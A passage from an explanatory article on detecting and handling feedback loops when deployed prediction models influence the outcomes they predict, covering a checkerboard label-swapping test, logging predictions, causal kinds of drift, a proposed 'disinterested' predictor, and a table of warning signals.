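3. Within each block of 1,000, compare the first 100 applicants with the last 100 to see whether correctly or incorrectly labelled cases have become more common.
4. After 100,000 applicants, test whether these changes differ between correct and incorrect labels.

If approvals attract similar applicants, people who repay will become more common in whichever bands currently have the "will repay" label. Because the labels keep swapping, an unrelated trend in incomes is unlikely to match the swaps.

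In simulations, the test detected strong feedback almost every time and weak feedback less often. Longer blocks made weak feedback easier to detect because it had more time to build up. Without any feedback, the test gave a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they tested at the 1% level, which should give a false alarm in about 1% of runs. A single alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

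They compared the checkerboard with two standard drift detectors. DDM, which detects rising errors, never reliably found the feedback, because feedback can make a model more accurate. ADWIN was used to detect changes in the inputs. When the monitored model caused strong feedback, ADWIN did better than the checkerboard in all but the weakest case, but it cannot distinguish changes caused by the model from changes caused by something else.

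The checkerboard test can miss feedback for several reasons:

- Once a model has reached a stable state, the population stops changing and there is little left to detect. In simulations with such a model, detection had already dropped when the model made 25% of the decisions and the checkerboard the rest.
- One class may be too rare. The test found nothing in credit-card data with 0.172% fraud, although Gower-Winter and colleagues had added feedback to it.
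- Outside changes that come more often than the labels swap can hide the feedback. A group of applicants that drifts from one band into another within a block can also cause a false alarm.

These tests used only artificial feedback because no suitable real data existed. The method would also lead the lender to approve many people who can't repay and refuse many who can, because each band has the wrong label for any given applicant about half the time. A video site might accept such errors on a small share of its traffic, but a hospital could not.

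### Recording what the model predicted

Companies often keep the inputs and the outcome of each case but throw away the prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show what this costs when predictions affect outcomes. Suppose each unit of prediction adds α units to the outcome, and a new model replaces the one that was running when the data were collected. For squared error, a model trained only on inputs and outcomes then has an extra error of

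α² × (average squared difference between the two models' predictions)

If α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 4 units, the extra error is 4, no matter how much old data there is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore train a second model that takes both the old prediction and the person's features as inputs. The builder can then enter a new model's predictions into this second model to estimate what would happen after the new model's release.

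Recording the prediction is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the true equation is y = 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ the prediction, and the old model always predicted ŷ = 4x. Every record then satisfies y = 4x, so the records don't show how much of y comes from x and how much from the prediction. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature posed the same problem in the older climate emulators. In experiments with census data and simulated feedback, adding the prediction as an input made the estimates worse in a case like this.

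Randomized predictions solve the problem, but only for predictions that the old model sometimes made for similar people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two situations in which the effect can be estimated without randomization.

The old model may be more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose it predicted 4x + x², and the outcome is 4x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of x is a straight line, the x² term in the outcome must come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5. But if the direct effect is also curved, this estimate is wrong, and we can't detect the error from the records.

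The model may also sort people into a few classes, such as patients a hospital phones and patients it doesn't. Patients with a predicted risk of 20.1% get a call and those with 19.9% don't, although the two groups are almost identical, so a sudden drop in readmissions at the threshold is the effect of the call. This comparison measures the effect for borderline patients, and applying the result to patients at much higher risk requires assuming that the call helps everyone equally.

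All these results assume that a prediction affects only the person it is about and doesn't change the features. The further a new model's predictions are from the old one's, the more the estimate depends on such assumptions, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing a model in small steps. A useful log would record, for each case, the inputs, the model version, the published prediction, any noise added to it, what people then did and the outcome.

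### Finding out what caused the drift

Fybish and Susnjak call drift endogenous if the model caused it and exogenous if something else did. An ageing population causes exogenous drift for a hospital's model. A triage system that alters patients' arrival times causes endogenous drift.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use the same two words differently. They classify drift by which part of a structural causal model has changed, regardless of who changed it. The examples in the table apply their five kinds of drift to hospital readmissions.

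| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the model | Patients are older | How each variable responds to its causes |
| Endogenous | How a variable responds to its causes | Doctors discharge equally ill patients sooner | Readmission risk, given all its direct causes |
| Target | How the outcome responds to its causes | A new drug lowers the risk of the same patients | The inputs, unless the outcome affects them |
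| Confounder | A common cause of a treatment and the outcome | More patients are severely ill | The treatment's effect at each level of severity |
| Structural | Which variables are causes | A new fee makes income a cause of readmission | The equations of the other variables |

What the builder should do depends on the kind of drift. If more patients are severely ill, a treatment may look worse in the records even though it works as well as before for each patient. Retraining could teach the model this misleading correlation. If the records don't include severity, no one can tell from the data alone whether the treatment has become less effective. In simulations, Barboza and colleagues found that after a DDM alarm, discarding what the model had learned sometimes helped, but seemed to reduce accuracy at first in more complicated systems.

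Releasing a model can itself be a structural drift. Once the hospital phones patients because of their predicted risk, the prediction affects whether they are readmitted. If nobody records the calls, the effect looks like target drift, as if the illness had become milder.

To find out whether the model caused a change in outcomes, the builder needs places where it isn't running, such as a long-term holdout. Suppose readmissions fall from 30% to 20% in hospitals that use the model and from 30% to 26% in randomly chosen hospitals that don't. Outside causes then account for about 4 percentage points of the fall and the model for about 6, provided it doesn't affect the other hospitals.

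### Publishing a prediction as an intervention

A predictor could instead account for its own influence before publishing a forecast. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose causal model includes its published predictions as variables. The system treats publishing a forecast q as an intervention, do(published forecast = q), much as Ortega and colleagues had a model treat its own actions. It can then estimate how likely an event would be if it published 10%, 20% or any other number.

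A program separate from the predictor looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If several forecasts qualify, it chooses one by written criteria that people can inspect, such as safety. If none qualifies, it can publish the one with the smallest gap between forecast and result. It can also withhold a forecast that seems too dangerous. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for what its forecasts bring about, which is meant to remove any incentive to steer events.

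For the bank run, every forecast would be correct, so the program could choose 0%. The hospital would have no correct forecast, and the gap between forecast and outcome would be smallest at exactly 20%, where patients get no call and 30% return. A forecast just above 20% has almost the same gap, but it triggers the call and reduces readmissions to 10%. The hospital would therefore need a further rule that takes patients' health into account.

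The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a predictor but no finished system. A predictor can estimate the effect of publishing a forecast only if its data and assumptions determine that effect, and the logs above were not enough to determine it. Outcomes that follow a published forecast can also enter the training data for a later version of the predictor, so a feedback loop between successive versions remains possible.

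### Signals to watch

Most warning signs have more than one possible explanation. Retraining the model can remove a sign without fixing its cause, so it is usually worth finding the right explanation first.

| Signal | What it can mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow in the same direction after each retraining | The model reinforces its own predictions, or there is an outside trend | Pause automatic retraining and compare with places that don't use the model |
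| Predictions swing up and down from one retraining to the next | Actions based on the predictions cancel them | Retrain in smaller steps, or predict the outcome without the action |
| Retraining changes nothing | There is no feedback, or the model is stable but possibly bad | Try a different policy on a small randomized group |
| The AUC rises after release | The model has improved, or people predicted to do badly now get worse treatment | Check who gained or lost treatment and how they fared |
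| Calibration gets worse | The action worked, the action did harm, or something outside changed | Compare outcomes between randomized groups before retraining |
| Noise in published predictions appears in later ones | The model affects its own inputs | Measure how strong the effect is, and limit the model's use if it grows |
| The noise leaves no trace | There is no feedback, or it is slow or affects only outcomes | Keep the noise constant for longer if that is safe, and look for it in outcomes |
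| Inputs drift only where the model runs | The model probably caused the drift | Trace which decision changed the inputs, and test a change to it |
| Inputs drift everywhere | The cause is outside, or the model's effects have spread | Find out which causal relation changed, then update that part |
| People follow the model more or less often than before | The policy has changed although the model hasn't | Evaluate people and model together again |
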